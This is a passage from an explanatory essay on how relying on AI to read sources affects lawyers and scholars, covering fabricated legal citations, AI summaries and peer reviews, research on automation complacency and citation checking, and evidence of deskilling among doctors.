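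The same goes for later cases. Midwest Frontier AI lists a Colorado lawyer whose licence was temporarily suspended after he used AI and blamed an intern, an Iowa lawyer who paid a penalty in 2025, and a federal prosecutor in North Carolina with a 30-year career who reportedly used AI to catch up on a filing and resigned in 2026. Deadlines and misplaced trust recur in such accounts. Loss of skill may also have played a part, but courts can't determine that and don't need to, because federal rules require lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry into the law before they sign a filing. A lawyer who didn't read the case has broken that rule whether or not they still had the skill to read it.

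Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions from around the world that deal with AI-fabricated material. It contains hundreds of decisions, but it cannot measure how often lawyers misread. A case enters the database only if an opponent or a judge notices the fabrication and a court then mentions it in a decision. The total also grows as more people use AI and courts become more alert, even if each user is as careful as before. Many of the filings come from people who represent themselves and never trained as lawyers, so they had no professional reading skill to lose.

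The database also overrepresents invented cases and quotations, because they are much easier to catch than a misreading of a real judgment. A lawyer whose opponent has caught a false quotation can replace it with genuine words from the same judgment and leave her argument unchanged. The filing would then pass every quick check, but she and the judge would each have to read the judgment to find out whether it supports her argument.

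## What happens when scholars use AI to read the literature

Scholars who misdescribe a source run less risk than lawyers, because no opponent has a reason to look for the mistake. The main check comes from peer reviewers, usually unpaid experts who read a manuscript before a journal or conference accepts it. Authors now use AI to find and summarise the papers they cite, and some reviewers use it to assess manuscripts.

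### How much reading scholars delegate

In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. A Chinese press account of the study, 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), gives 28% for reading and learning and 27% for writing and communication. The reading and learning category may include questions about unfamiliar concepts as well as requests to summarise papers.

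All three researchers work for OpenAI, one of them as a contractor. To protect privacy, they had software sort the messages and did not read them, so nobody could check the sorting by hand. The scientists had also signed up for the plan, which suggests they were keener on AI than most. Broader surveys show that AI use is common and growing, though they cover every kind of use. Issues in Science and Technology's *Charting a Course for AI in Science* cites a global survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools in 2025, up from 37% a year earlier. Российская газета's *Около 85% ученых применяют искусственный интеллект в своей работе* (2026) reports that 85% of about 1,200 scientists surveyed by Russia's Higher School of Economics used AI.

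One common use is deciding what to read. For *Reskilling Me Softly*, Passlack, Gerholz and Schlottmann (2025) interviewed 12 master's students at a German university, and six said they used AI to summarise papers. One said she used summaries to judge whether a paper was relevant without having to read through it first. Scholars have long used abstracts this way, and nobody can read everything a search turns up. But while a student may discover that a summary exaggerated a finding, as AI summaries of science often do, when she opens the paper, she never opens it if the summary omits the finding she needed, and so doesn't discover the omission.

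### Time saved and time spent checking

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, combined a survey of 637 scientists with data on how people use Google's AI model Gemini. Nearly half the scientists used AI every day. They estimated that it saved them almost seven hours a week on average, and they spent most of that time on research.

Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89% of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of it checking the AI's work, and 46% spent more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, a tenth is 42 minutes and a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes.

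That is little time for checking claims against sources. When Fan and colleagues had postgraduates compare AI claims with the papers cited to support them, each claim took about five minutes. At that pace, 42 minutes a week is enough for eight claims, and an hour and three-quarters is enough for about twenty. Scholars would be quicker in their own field, but they presumably spend some of their checking time on code and data.

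About 44% of the scientists said the main bottleneck in their research had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. AI can propose an idea in seconds, but someone still has to test it. This shift mostly concerns laboratory work, but reading with AI also requires checking.

These figures are rough. The researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and most of the team worked for Google. People also judge their own productivity badly. In *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, a Chinese newspaper report by 许 (2026), Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville makes this point about similar estimates from OpenAI's study.

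In OpenAI's data, scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its work after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request required more expertise. This rate doesn't measure how often scientists checked answers against the sources, because it includes requests for ChatGPT to check itself, which require no reading, and leaves out checks that scientists made by opening the cited paper. In the accompanying survey of 251 participants, the most common difficulty was the time needed to check and correct answers, which 45% named.

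### The illusion of understanding

Even a scholar whose AI never makes a mistake might overestimate what she has understood. The anthropologist Messeri and the psychologist Crockett make the best-known version of this argument in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). They describe four roles that scientists imagine for AI, and two involve reading. The "Oracle" searches and summarises the literature, and the "Arbiter" judges papers and research proposals.

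Messeri and Crockett point out that no scientist can understand everything alone, so scientists depend on what other people know. This works if they trust the right people, but Messeri and Crockett think scientists are likely to trust AI whether or not it deserves it. In experiments, people trusted AI more when the task seemed objective, when it was difficult, and when they had a lot of work, all of which are true of scientific research. People also prefer simple, broad explanations, and an AI summary of a whole literature is both.

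People tend to mistake access to knowledge for knowledge of their own. In one experiment, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well said they understood it better themselves, though nobody had explained it to them. People who searched the internet for explanations overestimated what they knew, and so did students who answered test questions with AI. Messeri and Crockett conclude that a scientist who uses AI may come to believe she understands a subject more deeply than she does.

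Messeri and Crockett then extend the argument from individuals to science as a whole. If AI makes some research faster, more scientists will choose questions and methods that suit it. They may not notice that research is narrowing, because the number of findings keeps rising. Errors also become harder to find when fewer people approach a problem differently. Messeri and Crockett consider the risk low for routine tasks and for work that a scientist could do herself. But they argue that more accurate models won't remove the problem, because the illusion is about the scientist's own understanding.

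Some critics object that scientists have always relied on experts whose work they could not follow. The philosopher Ortmann argues that relying on AI requires only that it has proved reliable. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) replies that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but that science also aims at understanding, and a result that no human understands leaves that understanding incomplete.

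That reply works better for AI discoveries than for AI summaries. When a chatbot summarises a paper that people wrote, its authors understand the work even if the person citing it doesn't. This can also happen when she relies on a colleague's account. Ortmann's condition is also hard to meet at present, because AI systems have often attached claims to papers that do not support them.

*Against the Pathologization of Scientific Understanding* argues that a different paper on the same theme mistakes the limitations of individual scientists for failures of the whole system. Science can tolerate a lot of individual overconfidence if other people read the same work and object. This defence is weaker if those people use the same AI and get the same summary.

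The evidence on whether AI narrows science is mixed. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that scientists who use AI gain influence while science as a whole covers a smaller range of topics, as Messeri and Crockett predicted. But Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) found that using language models led researchers to discover more diverse earlier literature. Both findings could be true, since scientists might draw on a wider range of papers to study a smaller range of topics. Neither study tested whether researchers understood the papers.

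Experiments on learning bear more directly on the illusion, but their results also conflict. The English and Turkish pupils who learned less with a chatbot did not notice, whereas people who learned from AI in Melumad and Yun's experiments seem to have realised that their knowledge was shallow. None of these people were scholars. Training might make scientists better at noticing what they don't understand, at least in their own field, but they also have more reason to feel confident.

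### Citing papers without reading them

Scholars cited papers they had not read long before chatbots existed. In *Read Before You Cite!* (2003), Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated how often this happened by studying misprints in references to a famous physics paper. Someone who copies a reference from another paper's bibliography will copy its misprints too. Of about 4,300 citations, 196 contained a misprint, but only 45 of the misprints were different, and one appeared 78 times. Two people are unlikely to make the same error in a page number by chance, so they treated the 45 as original mistakes and the other 151 as copies. They concluded that only about a fifth of the people who cited a paper had read it.

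The estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a physicist can read a paper carefully and still copy the reference to save typing. But it shows that many scholars copied references from one another without looking at the originals.

Hundreds of papers have cited "The art of writing a scientific article", which does not exist. The business scholar Anne-Wil Harzing described in 2017 how a colleague, Pieter Kroonenberg, had traced the citations. The article was a made-up example from a publisher's formatting instructions. Most authors had probably left it in the template by accident, and reviewers and editors had not removed it.

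Chatbots can invent a different reference for every paper, with plausible authors and a title that suits the argument. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, looked for such references in 4,841 papers that NeurIPS, one of the largest and most competitive AI conferences, had accepted for 2025 after peer review. Its software searched for each reference online, and people then checked the ones it could not match. In January 2026 the company reported at least 100 invented references in about 1% of the papers.

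An invented reference is in one respect better evidence of unread citation than a copied misprint, because nobody can have read a paper that does not exist. But some of the references were garbled versions of real papers, so an author may have read the original and then let a chatbot format the bibliography. GPTZero also has a commercial interest in finding problems. Even if nobody had read any of these sources, 1% of papers is far below the level of unread citation that Simkin and Roychowdhury inferred for physics.

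The two figures measure different things, so we can't conclude from them that scholars have become more careful. Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated how many people cited real papers without reading them, while GPTZero counted only references that match no paper. An author who asks an AI system with web search for a source to support a sentence will usually get a real paper with correct page numbers. If she cites it without reading it, the reference will have no misprint or invented title to reveal that. Others can catch her only by reading the paper and finding that it doesn't support the sentence, just as they would have to read a real judgment to find that a lawyer had misdescribed it.

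### Peer reviews written by AI

Reviewers are supposed to do that kind of reading, but they have more and more papers to review. The main conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, according to *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026). Graduate students and other early-career researchers do much of the reviewing and are rarely paid for it.

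Surveys disagree about how many reviewers use AI. In IOP Publishing's *AI and peer review 2025* (2025), a physics publisher's survey, 32% of respondents said they used it to support their reviewing. *How scientists are using AI in 2026* (Margolis, 2026) reports that a survey by another publisher, Frontiers, found that more than half did. OpenAI analyzed messages instead of relying on what people admit, and found that more than a quarter of the scientists had used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, according to 许. Many journals restrict or prohibit using AI this way.

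IOP Publishing found that reviewers who used AI most often wrote the review themselves and had AI improve the grammar and flow. These reviewers had read the manuscript, but someone who uploads it and submits whatever the AI returns may not have opened it.

Two groups have tried to measure AI use from the text of peer reviews. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), Liang and colleagues compared how often certain words appeared in reviews for four AI conferences with how often people and language models normally use them. Adjectives such as "commendable" and "meticulous" had suddenly become much more common. This method cannot identify a particular AI-written review, but it can estimate the share of AI text in a large collection. They estimated that share at 6.5% to 16.9%, depending on the conference.

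In November 2025 Pangram Labs, another detection company, classified each of about 75,800 reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. Its software, trained on examples of human and AI writing, labelled about 21% as entirely AI-written and found signs of AI in more than half. The rise from the earlier estimates suggests growing use but doesn't establish it, because the methods and conferences differ. AI researchers probably use chatbots more than other scholars do.

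Neither method can detect whether the reviewer read the paper. A reviewer could read it closely, type rough notes and have a chatbot turn them into a review that Pangram would label as AI-written. Liang and colleagues found some indirect evidence of less engagement. AI text was more common in reviews submitted close to the deadline, reviews with lower self-reported confidence, and reviews by people who were less likely to answer the authors' replies. Reviewers may leave replies unanswered because they haven't read the paper and find it hard to respond, or because they are short of time.

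Authors may still be better off with the AI's review. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with well-paid experts' reviews that editors and authors had considered unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure the researchers could construct. They cite two other comparisons with conflicting results. Human reviewers of 119 *BMJ Open* articles raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which came from AI, and they preferred the AI's on five of seven criteria.

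If King and Worthington are right, the case against undisclosed AI reviews holds even if the reviews are good. An editor who asks three experts for reviews wants three independent readings, but gets much less if they all consult the same model. The AAAI avoided this problem at its 2026 conference by adding one labelled AI review to the human ones for each of 22,977 papers. The human reviewers still have to read the paper, though they might put in less effort if they expect the AI to find the mistakes.

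### Whether scholars are losing skill

Fabricated references and AI-written reviews are evidence of what scholars did on one occasion, which may differ from what they are able to do. A reviewer who let AI assess a manuscript on the night of the deadline might have found its flaws herself if she had started a week earlier.

The students Passlack and colleagues interviewed considered critical reflection important when using AI, but said they did less of it because they relied on AI to save time. They also believed they would do better work without AI, but used it anyway. Their motives seemed to affect what they reported. Students interested in the work for its own sake feared losing skills, while those who worked for grades or other rewards tended to say they had gained some.

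All 12 students had written academic papers without AI during their bachelor's degrees, so they could compare working with and without it. But the interviews lasted about 20 minutes each, and nobody tested how well the students read.

In *Healthy skepticism in AI*, the data visualisation researchers Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026) go further and list reading comprehension among the skills that AI can erode, because people who delegate reading get less practice in evaluating sources. They base this partly on their experience as teachers and researchers, and did not measure the effect.

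Skill loss among scholars is therefore inferred from experiments with other people, which suggest that people do worse on a task after letting AI do it for them during practice. The results probably apply less to an experienced professor than to a doctoral student who is still learning to find the weak point in a method. Early-career researchers do much of the reviewing, and it is one way they get that practice.

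### Texts that scholars could not read before

For most texts, the alternative to reading with AI is not reading them at all, so a comparison with careful unaided reading can be misleading. No historian knows every language in which people wrote about her subject, and no biologist can read every new paper on a common disease. Kusumegi and colleagues found that language models lower barriers for scientists who are not native speakers of English, the language of most leading journals. Scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues reported more insights from other fields.

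AI has even recovered texts that nobody could read. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 turned a library of papyrus scrolls at Herculaneum into lumps of carbon that fall apart if anyone unrolls them. In 2023, three students trained AI models to detect traces of ink in X-ray scans of one closed scroll, and they recovered more than 2,000 Greek letters. Papyrologists, whose training let them question the AI's results, then read the new text closely, judging doubtful letters from the images and working out what the author was arguing.

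Messeri and Crockett warn that people working outside their own field lack the expertise to recognise when a result is too good to be true, and cite evidence that they also trust AI more. A historian who knows no Chinese can now search a Chinese archive in translation and find documents she would otherwise have missed. But if her argument depends on whether an official "ordered" or "allowed" something, she needs someone who can read the original.

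## Why readers stop checking a system that usually works

The lawyers who filed invented cases could have looked them up, and most scholars who cite a paper from its AI summary could open the paper. Psychologists and engineers studied similar lapses among pilots and plant operators decades before chatbots appeared. They found that people watch a machine less closely once it has worked well for a while, even if they know it can fail.

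Failing to check a system because it usually works is called automation complacency. It overlaps with automation bias, which means following an automated system's output over other available evidence, or missing what the system fails to flag. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls the first kind of automation bias an error of commission and the second an error of omission. Suppose an AI summary of the storage contract says that the warehouse must pay for losses caused by its negligence. A lawyer who has seen the word "solely" in the contract but still advises her client to expect payment commits an error of commission. She also commits an error of omission if the summary leaves out a deadline for claims and she never looks for one.

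### Why people are poor monitors

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why operators in industrial plants stop checking automation that usually works. Engineers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, then ask the same operator to make sure the automation is working. Studies going back to 1950 had shown that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Plants can use an alarm instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and an operator won't if it has worked for a long time. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

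She also pointed out that a computer may weigh more information than a person can, and faster. The operator then can't follow its decisions and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. People who read a summary without the source are in much the same position, because they can only judge whether it sounds right. But unlike the operator, they can look in the contract and find the word "solely."

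Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to correct. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". An AI summary that drops a word fails inconspicuously, because the remaining sentence is grammatical and makes sense.

### The flight simulator experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Across two experiments, 40 people operated a simple flight simulator in four half-hour sessions. An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes what appears to be the first of these experiments in more detail.

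The 24 participants in that report had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick, manage the fuel in two tanks, and catch any faults that an automatic system missed on four gauges. Sixteen faults appeared on the gauges every ten minutes. For some participants the system always caught 14 of them, and for others it always caught 9. For the rest it alternated between 14 and 9 every ten minutes.

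People whose system alternated in reliability were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed. People whose system had constant reliability caught far fewer. They improved only when the researchers switched the automation off entirely for the last 20 minutes, and even then they did not catch up with the first group.

The researchers had told participants that the system was "not completely reliable" and that they had to supervise it, but had also told them to focus on the other two tasks. Both groups were able to spot faults, since they had caught most of them when they monitored the gauges by hand during practice.

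Among people using systems whose reliability stayed constant, those whose system missed 2 faults in 16 were no more complacent than those whose system missed 7. But only about six people used each system, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. Parasuraman and colleagues had expected consistency to matter because people tend to form a fixed opinion of a device when they first use it. They suspected that complacency would also be a problem with systems that are right more than 99% of the time, but they did not test any.

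In the second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch. They were very good at catching the failures, whether or not the system's reliability varied. Complacency therefore seems to depend on having other tasks to do at the same time.

### How trust confirms itself

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey built on this result in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of the research. They explained both complacency and automation bias as effects of limited attention. When several tasks compete for it, people move their attention away from the one that a machine seems to be handling. Because the machine is usually right, neglecting it rarely has visible consequences, and this encourages more neglect until people notice a failure, which discourages it.

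The flight simulator shows why people notice so few failures. When the system missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on above the gauges. If the participant also missed the fault, it corrected itself after ten seconds. The participant saw no sign that anything had gone wrong and had no reason to watch the gauges more carefully.

A lawyer who starts using AI summaries of contracts might compare the first ten with the originals and find them accurate. She has other work, so she only skims the eleventh contract and doesn't open the twelfth, whose summary omits the word "solely" from a clause about fire damage. If there is never a fire, nobody notices the omission. As far as she knows, all twelve summaries were accurate, so she has even less reason to open the thirteenth contract. Better AI models could make this worse, because they make fewer of the obvious mistakes that would prompt her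 to check.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and beginners become complacent, and that simple practice does not cure it. They found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions could not prevent it. They also described people who looked at instrument readings that contradicted the machine's advice and followed the advice anyway, apparently without taking the readings in. A reader who opens a source only to confirm a summary can do the same.

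More recent medical studies suggest that expertise gives some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

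| Experience | AI suggestion correct | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists read the mammogram correctly about twice as often as the others, but they still got more than half of these cases wrong. The table does not show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions, so part of each gap may reflect help from correct ones. A real product would also be wrong less often than the system tested here.

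*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, found a larger benefit from training. Residents at the higher of two training levels had about 90% lower odds of automation bias. The residents worked from written case descriptions, which makes the task more like reading, but there were so few of them that the estimate could be far off.

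### From gauges to prose

Checking a summary differs from monitoring a gauge in ways that could reduce or increase complacency. An operator has seconds to respond, whereas a reader can usually return to the source later. Readers also don't have to watch an AI answer for half an hour, so the limits on sustained attention matter less. But anyone who looks at a faulty gauge can see the fault, whereas a faulty summary looks like a good one until the reader opens the source and finds the relevant passage.

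People who read with AI face all the conditions that Parasuraman and Manzey considered important for complacency. The output is mostly right, the readers have other work to do, and they seldom learn of the errors they missed. Complacency is therefore likely, but only experiments with AI text can show how common it is.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people check citations. In the experiment, 303 people each asked ten questions of their own on a website that answered with ChatGPT. Some people saw answers without citations, and others saw answers with one or five. People checked a citation for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or just under 10%. A check may have meant only hovering over the citation to see its web address, so people probably read sources less often than that. Still, 42% of the people who saw citations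 checked at least one.

People had little reason to check, since they were paid two dollars whatever they did and may have already known the answers to some of their questions. But in a smaller study, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) found low rates of checking references even though they had asked the 12 undergraduates to rate the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The rates were highest with ChatGPT, where the students hovered over about 22% of the references and clicked on about 12%. They were mostly satisfied with the answers, including those from systems with less accurate references. The sample is too small for precise figures, and nobody had told the students to use the references.

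### What people say about their checking

Readers appear more careful in surveys. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans who used AI at least monthly. Almost 95% said they sometimes verified its answers, most often by looking for more information online. Another 39 people said they never did, and 14 said they always did.

These answers are consistent with the low rates that Ding and colleagues observed. Someone who checks one answer in ten can truthfully say she sometimes checks. The survey shows that most people know how to check and see reasons to, but it doesn't measure how many errors they let through. On average, respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that they assume AI answers are accurate unless proven otherwise.

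The best-known survey on the subject has the same weakness. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025), from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, asked 319 people to describe 936 occasions on which they had used AI at work. People reported less critical thinking if they were more confident in the AI, and more if they were more confident in their own ability to do the task. They also said that their effort had shifted from gathering information to verifying it, and from solving problems to fitting the AI's answer into their work.

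The survey's result fits the research on complacency, but it is weak evidence that AI caused people to think less. Participants rated their own confidence and thinking, and no one examined their work or measured their reading or skill. They may have trusted AI most with easy tasks, which need less thought. Memory is also unreliable, because a reader who accepts a wrong summary without checking it won't remember a mistake. Some people who reported less effort may have worked efficiently.

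### Whether people notice planted errors

Warren and colleagues tested whether people notice a chatbot's mistakes in an experiment with 5,151 Americans. Each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer for at least 30 seconds and then rated its accuracy from one to five. About half saw an answer with a planted error, which told them to water a snake plant every day, multiplied force by mass instead of dividing in a physics problem, or gave five times the correct starting dose of a blood pressure drug. The rest saw a correct answer on one of the same topics.

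People rated the correct answers 3.78 on average and the wrong ones 3.63, an effect size of only 0.16. When the researchers then revealed that an answer was wrong, trust in the chatbot fell sharply. People clearly cared about accuracy, but most could not see the error.

The experiment is better evidence of what people can tell from an answer alone than of whether they check it. Participants had only a screenshot, so they couldn't open the answer's sources, and few people know the dose of labetalol. A reader who has a summary but not the source has the same difficulty.

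Reasoning puzzles are different because people can work out the answer for themselves. *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, by Shaw and Nave, describes three experiments in which 1,372 people attempted puzzles designed to have tempting wrong answers. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* reports that people got about 46% of the puzzles right without AI, 71% when the chatbot was right and 31% when it was wrong. In the first experiment, people who opened the chat followed its wrong advice about 80% of the time.

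The 80% figure may exaggerate how often people abandoned good judgment to follow the AI, since they probably opened the chat most often when they were stuck and would have been wrong anyway. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 31% is better evidence. The chatbot's errors were assigned at random, so its bad advice must have led some people to miss questions they would otherwise have got right. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

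Doctors in ordinary practice may be more resistant. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which some doctors saw patients using a chatbot's assessment. If they had copied its conclusions, their notes should have differed from those of doctors without it. A statistical comparison found little difference between the two sets of notes, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly.

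That is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't prove that the doctors checked the assessment. They might have ignored it, or it might have agreed with what they would have written. They also had the patient in front of them. A doctor who has to examine the patient anyway will see evidence that contradicts the chatbot without looking for it, but a lawyer who delegates reading a contract won't.

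None of these experiments gave people a document and a faulty summary of it, then measured whether they compared the two. Until someone does that with readers who have other work to do, the evidence for complacency in close reading comes only from similar tasks.

### Citations, explanations and fluent style

Developers add citations so that people can check an answer. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, citations made people trust the answers more, even when the links were random, taken from other people's questions. People trusted random links less than relevant ones, so some must have noticed. Five citations raised trust no more than one.

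In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 Americans AI search results on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Links increased trust, and broken or invented links increased it as much as valid ones. Many readers seem to take a citation as a sign that someone has already checked the answer, and so see no reason to open the link.

It is less clear whether distrust makes people check. Ding and colleagues found that people who checked a citation trusted the answer less, but they may have checked because they were already suspicious, or they may have become suspicious because of what they found. In Li and Aral's experiment, people who trusted AI more clicked more links but spent less time evaluating the results. Click counts can therefore overstate how carefully people check, since a student may click a link only to confirm that the page exists.

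Labels showing the AI's confidence have not helped much either. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants rated answers labeled high-confidence 3.77 for accuracy and those labeled low-confidence 3.62. This gap was about as large as the one between right and wrong answers, even though the labels were unrelated to whether an answer was right. In interviews, people disagreed about what the labels meant. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked the answer, so she did not need to. Li and Aral found that highlighting the AI's confidence made people trust the text less, whether that confidence was high or low.

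*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that AI explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. An explanation comes from the same system as the answer, so if an AI has misread "loss arising solely from negligence", its explanation of why the warehouse must pay will probably repeat the misreading. A reader who follows each step will still feel that she has checked the answer.

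Fluent writing is the most common explanation and the least tested. In *Teaching Legal Research in the Generative AI Era*, Thomas argues that students mistake well-written answers for accurate ones and extend their trust in established legal databases to the AI tools those databases now offer, but she gives no data. Shaw makes a similar point in an account by Wharton Executive Education (2026), saying that AI answers sound confident and show few signs of doubt. The idea is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether fluent language increases automation bias. Such a study would have to present the same wrong claim in polished and clumsy prose and compare how often people check it.

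Readers are also less likely to notice an error that suits them. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman cite a study of judges in Shenzhen, China, who decided a case first and then had AI write the justification. The study's researchers warned that judges can easily overlook errors in arguments that support their own decisions. Some of the Pakistani judges used JudgeGPT in the same way, so they would be checking for mistakes in reasoning they already wanted to accept.

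### Complacency is not loss of skill

A complacent reader could find the error but does not look for it. A deskilled reader looks and does not find it.

The flight simulator experiments suggest a way to tell complacency from lost skill. Parasuraman and colleagues knew that participants could catch faults because participants had first been tested doing the task by hand, and those with no other task caught failures efficiently. An equivalent test for readers would be to give someone the contract and the summary, tell her that they disagree, and allow her plenty of time. If she finds "solely", her earlier failure was complacency. If she doesn't, she may have lost the skill or never had it.

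By this standard, none of the results on planted errors is evidence of deskilling. Shaw and Nave's participants did not become worse at puzzles from one question to the next. Someone can miss such errors on the first day she uses AI, and she could stop missing them as soon as she has a reason to check.

Failing to check a source and being unable to read it closely call for different remedies. Someone who can already read a contract but doesn't open it gains little from more practice in close reading. Requiring people to open the contract also does little if they can't tell which words matter. Over time, though, not checking could weaken the ability to read closely, because a reader who stops opening sources also stops practising.

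### When checking less is reasonable

Calling a reader complacent implies that she should have checked more, which isn't always true, because confirming a correct summary takes time she could spend on something else. In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this objection to the early experiments. They argued that even someone who divides her attention perfectly between several tasks will miss some failures, so missed failures alone do not prove complacency. Researchers would have to show that she looked less often than she should have. The people in the flight simulator had followed an instruction to focus on the other tasks.

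Suppose a lawyer whose time is worth $300 an hour takes five minutes to check a claim, as the postgraduates did in the test by Fan and colleagues. Each check costs $25. If one claim in a hundred is wrong and she always catches the error, she spends $2,500 on average for each error she finds. That is worth paying if the error concerns who pays for a warehouse full of stock, but not if she only wants to know which of 40 articles to read first.

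The calculation usually goes wrong because it depends on the error rate, which the lawyer can estimate only from the errors she has noticed. The less she checks, the fewer she notices. If one claim in ten is wrong, finding an error costs only $250, and she should check far more often. But if she has stopped checking, the summaries will look as good to her as they would at a lower error rate.

A tool that is right 99% of the time may be right much less often on unusual clauses, which are the ones that disputes depend on. Nielsen and colleagues suspect that judges will turn to AI mostly in hard cases, where they are less certain and so rely on it more, and where it is more likely to fail. Their example is Kevin Newsom, an American appeals judge, who asked chatbots whether an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy after he had spent hours on the question and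 dictionaries had not settled it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Deferring saves them the most effort in those cases, but it also means they check least where errors are hardest to detect.

The person who saves time by skipping a check may not be the one harmed by a mistake. A busy lawyer who skips a check saves five minutes and will probably never be caught, but her client could lose the value of the stock. A reader who relies on a summary for her own purposes can decide how much risk to accept, but a lawyer or peer reviewer is also deciding for other people.

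People's behaviour also fits the rational account only in part. If the participants in the flight simulator had weighed the effort of checking against its benefits, those whose system missed 7 of 16 faults should have watched it more closely than those whose system missed 2, but apparently they did not. An experiment described in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* tested whether money would make people more careful. The researchers chose an AI model that was usually wrong on their questions, so that participants who relied on it could not be sensibly trusting a reliable tool. People with the AI answered 9% of the questions correctly, compared with 27% for people without it. Paying for correct answers raised the AI group's score to only 16%.

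The participants could not have known in advance that this model was so bad. Most AI answers they had seen elsewhere were probably right, so relying on another one may have seemed reasonable. Their trust came from other systems and other questions, as when a law student trusts a new AI tool because the database behind it has been reliable for decades. A reader who wants to know how far to trust an AI system with contracts has to compare some of its summaries with the contracts, and keep checking after the first ten prove accurate.

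## How a profession loses a skill or fails to pass it on

If many lawyers rely on AI summaries instead of reading the contracts, experienced lawyers could get worse at close reading and new lawyers could fail to learn it. No known study has tracked either process in reading. The nearest evidence on experienced people comes from doctors, pilots and accountants who had to work without a machine they were used to.

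### Doctors who worked without AI again

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. Four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021 and used it only on some dates, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 colonoscopies before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of the 648 afterwards.

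That is a steep fall for such experienced people, and AI may not have caused all of it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the start of 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but more of the later patients were men, who have more. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower in the later patients, but the two groups may also have differed in ways that nobody recorded.

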